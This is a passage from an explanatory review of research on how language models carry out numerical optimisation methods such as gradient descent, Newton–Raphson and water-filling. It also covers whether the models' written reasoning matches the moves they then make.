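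The model often misread its history. In a separate test, the researchers asked it to find the earlier trial that best matched an instruction, such as hitting close to the net. It picked the best trial 39% of the time and one of the ten best 84% of the time. Some of its written analyses must therefore have started from the wrong trials.

### Carrying out a named algorithm

In *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-3.5 to carry out gradient descent. The model first wrote down a loss function based on sample data. Then, for ten rounds, it calculated the gradient and updated the parameters at a given learning rate, reasoning in text as it went. With 3 to 48 variables, its final loss stayed close to that of a program running the same algorithm.

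With six variables, the model's loss was even lower than the program's. A model that followed the instructions exactly would have matched the program, so the lower loss means the model departed from the rule, though Guo and colleagues count the result as a success. They compared only final losses and excluded the most extreme runs, so it is hard to tell how many individual steps were correct.

GPT-3.5 did worse at hill climbing than at gradient descent. In hill climbing, it had to try raising and lowering each variable by one, one variable at a time, then compare the results and keep the best. Guo and colleagues infer that the model relied on its training, where gradient descent is more familiar than a custom rule. However, hill climbing also takes more calculation. With 48 variables, each round requires the loss at 96 neighbouring points, while a round of gradient descent requires one gradient.

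A program can do the arithmetic for the model. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 problems whose equations have to be solved step by step. In one condition, the model gave the numerical answer directly. In the other, it wrote down the equation and a starting guess, and a program applied Newton–Raphson, the version of Newton's method for solving equations. The average relative error was 100% for direct answers and 26% with the program.

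Most of that difference comes from 16 electronics problems, where the error fell from 510% to 35%. On the other 84, it fell only from about 28% to 24%. Kodathala and Vunnam say the exponential in the electronics equation magnified small mistakes. But the answers were diode voltages, which all lie between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts for the components in the test. Answering 0.65 volts every time would never be off by much more than 40%. The 510% average more likely came from a few answers in the wrong unit or about the wrong quantity.

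Newton–Raphson has almost no error when it starts from the right equation and a reasonable guess, so much of the error that remained with the program probably came from equations that the models got wrong. This error remained even though the program used the known answer, which an engineer would not have, to decide when it was close enough to stop.

The models did well on pipe-flow problems when they answered directly, with an average error of 8%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the standard charts and approximations for pipe friction, so an accurate direct answer may not come from hidden iteration. The study didn't test models writing out the iterations themselves, so it can't show how much of the gain they would have achieved by writing out the calculation without a program.

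### A claim about "latent space"

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason in writing. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked six open models, without a solver, to set the generators and voltages of a power grid so that it met demand at the lowest cost. With or without reasoning, the models met 55 to 60% of the constraints, and the researchers conclude that reasoning brought no systematic benefit.

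That overall score combines easier and harder checks. About 60% of the checks tested whether the generators and voltages stayed within their limits, and nearly every answer passed these. The rest tested the power-flow equations, which require power in and out to balance at each connection point, or bus. The table shows how often the models met these harder constraints.

| Model | 14 buses, ordinary | 14 buses, reasoning | 30 buses, ordinary | 30 buses, reasoning |
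|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The reasoning versions of the two 8B models did much better on the hard part, though they still failed about nine times in ten. The 32B pair showed no clear gain. The models in each pair also differed in training, so the ability to write out calculations may not be the only cause.

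Bernier and colleagues assert that language models cannot perform ten iterations of Newton–Raphson in their "latent space", meaning their activations, and therefore often guess the result. They did not examine any activations, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model iterated badly or not at all.

The claim is plausible for a single forward pass. In Giannou and colleagues' construction for classification, one Newton step takes more than 11 layers, so ten steps would take more than 110 layers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. A trained network might need fewer layers than this construction, though.

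### When the model already has the formula

Newer reasoning models can carry out a known method accurately until the problem gets too big. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 30 random instances at each problem size. The prompt gave the full objective and all the constraints, so the models didn't have to infer an unknown function from a history of tried points. The study is therefore mainly a test of how accurately they carry out a method.

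Two of the problems involved dividing limited power among communication channels, to maximise the total data rate in one and the data rate per unit of power in the other. The third, which only Gemini attempted, was to find the point closest to a given point while satisfying several constraints. An answer was valid if it had the right format and number of entries and met the constraints.

| Problem | Model | Valid answers, one attempt | Valid answers, up to five attempts |
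|---|---|---|---|
| Total data rate | o4-mini | About 50% at 90 channels | Above 50% up to 130 channels |
| Total data rate | Gemini 3 Flash | Above 50% up to 170 channels | Above 90% at 200 channels |
| Closest point | Gemini 3 Flash | Too few to analyse | 93% with 30 variables, 13% with 60 |

Valid answers were not always optimal. On a single attempt, Gemini found no allocation that maximized the total data rate when there were 190 or more channels. The data rate per unit of power was harder to optimize, and o4-mini found the optimum in only about 3% of instances with 40 channels.

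After each failed or suboptimal attempt, the models received a message saying, for example, how far they had exceeded the budget. The improvement over five attempts doesn't show that these messages helped. At 200 channels, Gemini's success rate on one attempt was between a third and a half. If each new attempt were independent, five would produce at least one valid answer in 87 to 97% of cases, which is about what Guo and Bereyhi observed. A run with five fresh attempts and no messages would have separated the effect of the messages from the effect of retrying.

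With more channels, the most common failure was a list of the wrong length. o4-mini often miscounted from 100 channels upwards. On smaller problems, the models more often exceeded the power budget by a little, and one such answer gives a good view of what went wrong. The best allocation fills every channel that receives power to a common level μ, so that channel i gets

xᵢ = max(μ − fᵢ, 0)

where fᵢ is the channel's noise level relative to its strength. With 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini used 60.45. Each of the four non-zero values that Guo and Bereyhi print is too high by about 0.0045, as if the model had applied the right formula with a slightly wrong μ.

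A summary of Gemini's reasoning on a similar problem shows the same method. Gemini added 300 units of power to noise levels that summed to 234, then divided by 50 channels to get a common level of 10.68. It never named this method, which is called water-filling, but it had read in the prompt that balanced levels tend to be better. The calculation uses no gradient or Newton steps. Gemini had the formula, so it could solve directly for the condition that the best allocation has to meet.

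### More room to write on a hidden function

Experiments on hidden functions show large benefits from keeping notes and running code. Hu and colleagues tested three Claude models on five disguised functions, with the models proposing one point at a time. Results improved in all 15 combinations of model and function when the models' earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. For Opus 5, the average gap from the optimum fell from 16.0 to 0.35 on Ackley and from 0.91 to 0.024 on Hartmann-6. The models could reason before each proposal in both conditions, so the comparison measures the benefit of keeping notes, not of writing them.

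In those notes, the models often recognised the textbook function and wrote down its name. The gap then tended to shrink by several orders of magnitude on the undisguised functions. It shrank more slowly on the disguised ones, where knowing the name no longer revealed the answer.

In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of code by running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at a high reasoning level, in two set-ups. In one, the model read the history and returned the next point, while in the other it worked as an agent that could also run Python. They scored each method from 0 to 1 for both speed and final quality on the 24 BBOB functions, with 100 evaluations after 20 starting points.

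| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.216 |
| Model with reasoning only | 0.460 |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 |
| TuRBO (Bayesian optimisation within a trust region) | 0.592 |
| Model with reasoning and code | 0.661 |

The model performed nearly as well as CMA-ES with reasoning alone, and it beat every numerical method in the comparison when it could use code. The agent also kept its files and conversation between proposals, so part of its advantage may have come from better notes.

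On one chip-design task, the agent fitted a linear model to the layouts it had already tried and used the pattern to build a new layout. Its best score rose from 0.551 after the first new evaluation to 0.664 after the fourth. Estimating slopes from a history and then moving along them is a gradient-like step, but here the Python interpreter did the calculation.

Ready-made tools added little. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent a Bayesian optimiser that could suggest points, the agent's average score on eight tasks fell from 0.589 to 0.574, and with a fuller set of tools it fell to 0.538. Even with the fuller set, the agent ran its own Python in more than half of the rounds.

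No published experiment seems to have given one model the same points and values and varied only how much it could write. Such a test could have the model write only the next point, meaningless filler and then the point, or an unrestricted calculation and then the point. The filler condition would show whether extra forward passes help even when the text contains no useful numbers. The closest result is from Nie and colleagues, whose models made better proposals after writing themselves a sentence of advice.

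### Do the written reasons match the moves?

A written calculation explains a model's proposal only if the model acts on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested whether a model does so in a gambling game where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The model had to score each option by combining that option's results so far with a bonus for being rarely tried, then choose the option with the highest score. Its written calculation identified the right option in 89% of cases. In those cases, it chose that option only about 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried.

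In *PaperGuide* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B played a version with three options and reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps. In those steps it chose the option that matched its reasoning 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random choice. The same model trained as an agent for reading research papers reached 50%.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes similar failures by gpt-oss-20b in a grid of open squares and walls. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Redko and colleagues found a less direct mismatch between what their models wrote and what they did, in that the models mentioned gradients but didn't calculate any.

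At each step in the grid study, the researchers also forced the model to choose a move before it had written any reasoning, and compared this with its choice afterwards. The same method would suit hidden functions. Comparing the points a model proposes from a history of tried points, before and after it writes its reasoning, would show how much the writing changed the step.

Researchers could also edit the model's written calculation. Suppose a model working on the three-point example has written that the slope at 2 is −2 and the curvature is 2, and is about to propose 3. If researchers change the written curvature to 4 and let the model continue, a model that uses its own calculation should propose 2.5. A model that still proposes 3 either detected the error or didn't use the written curvature.
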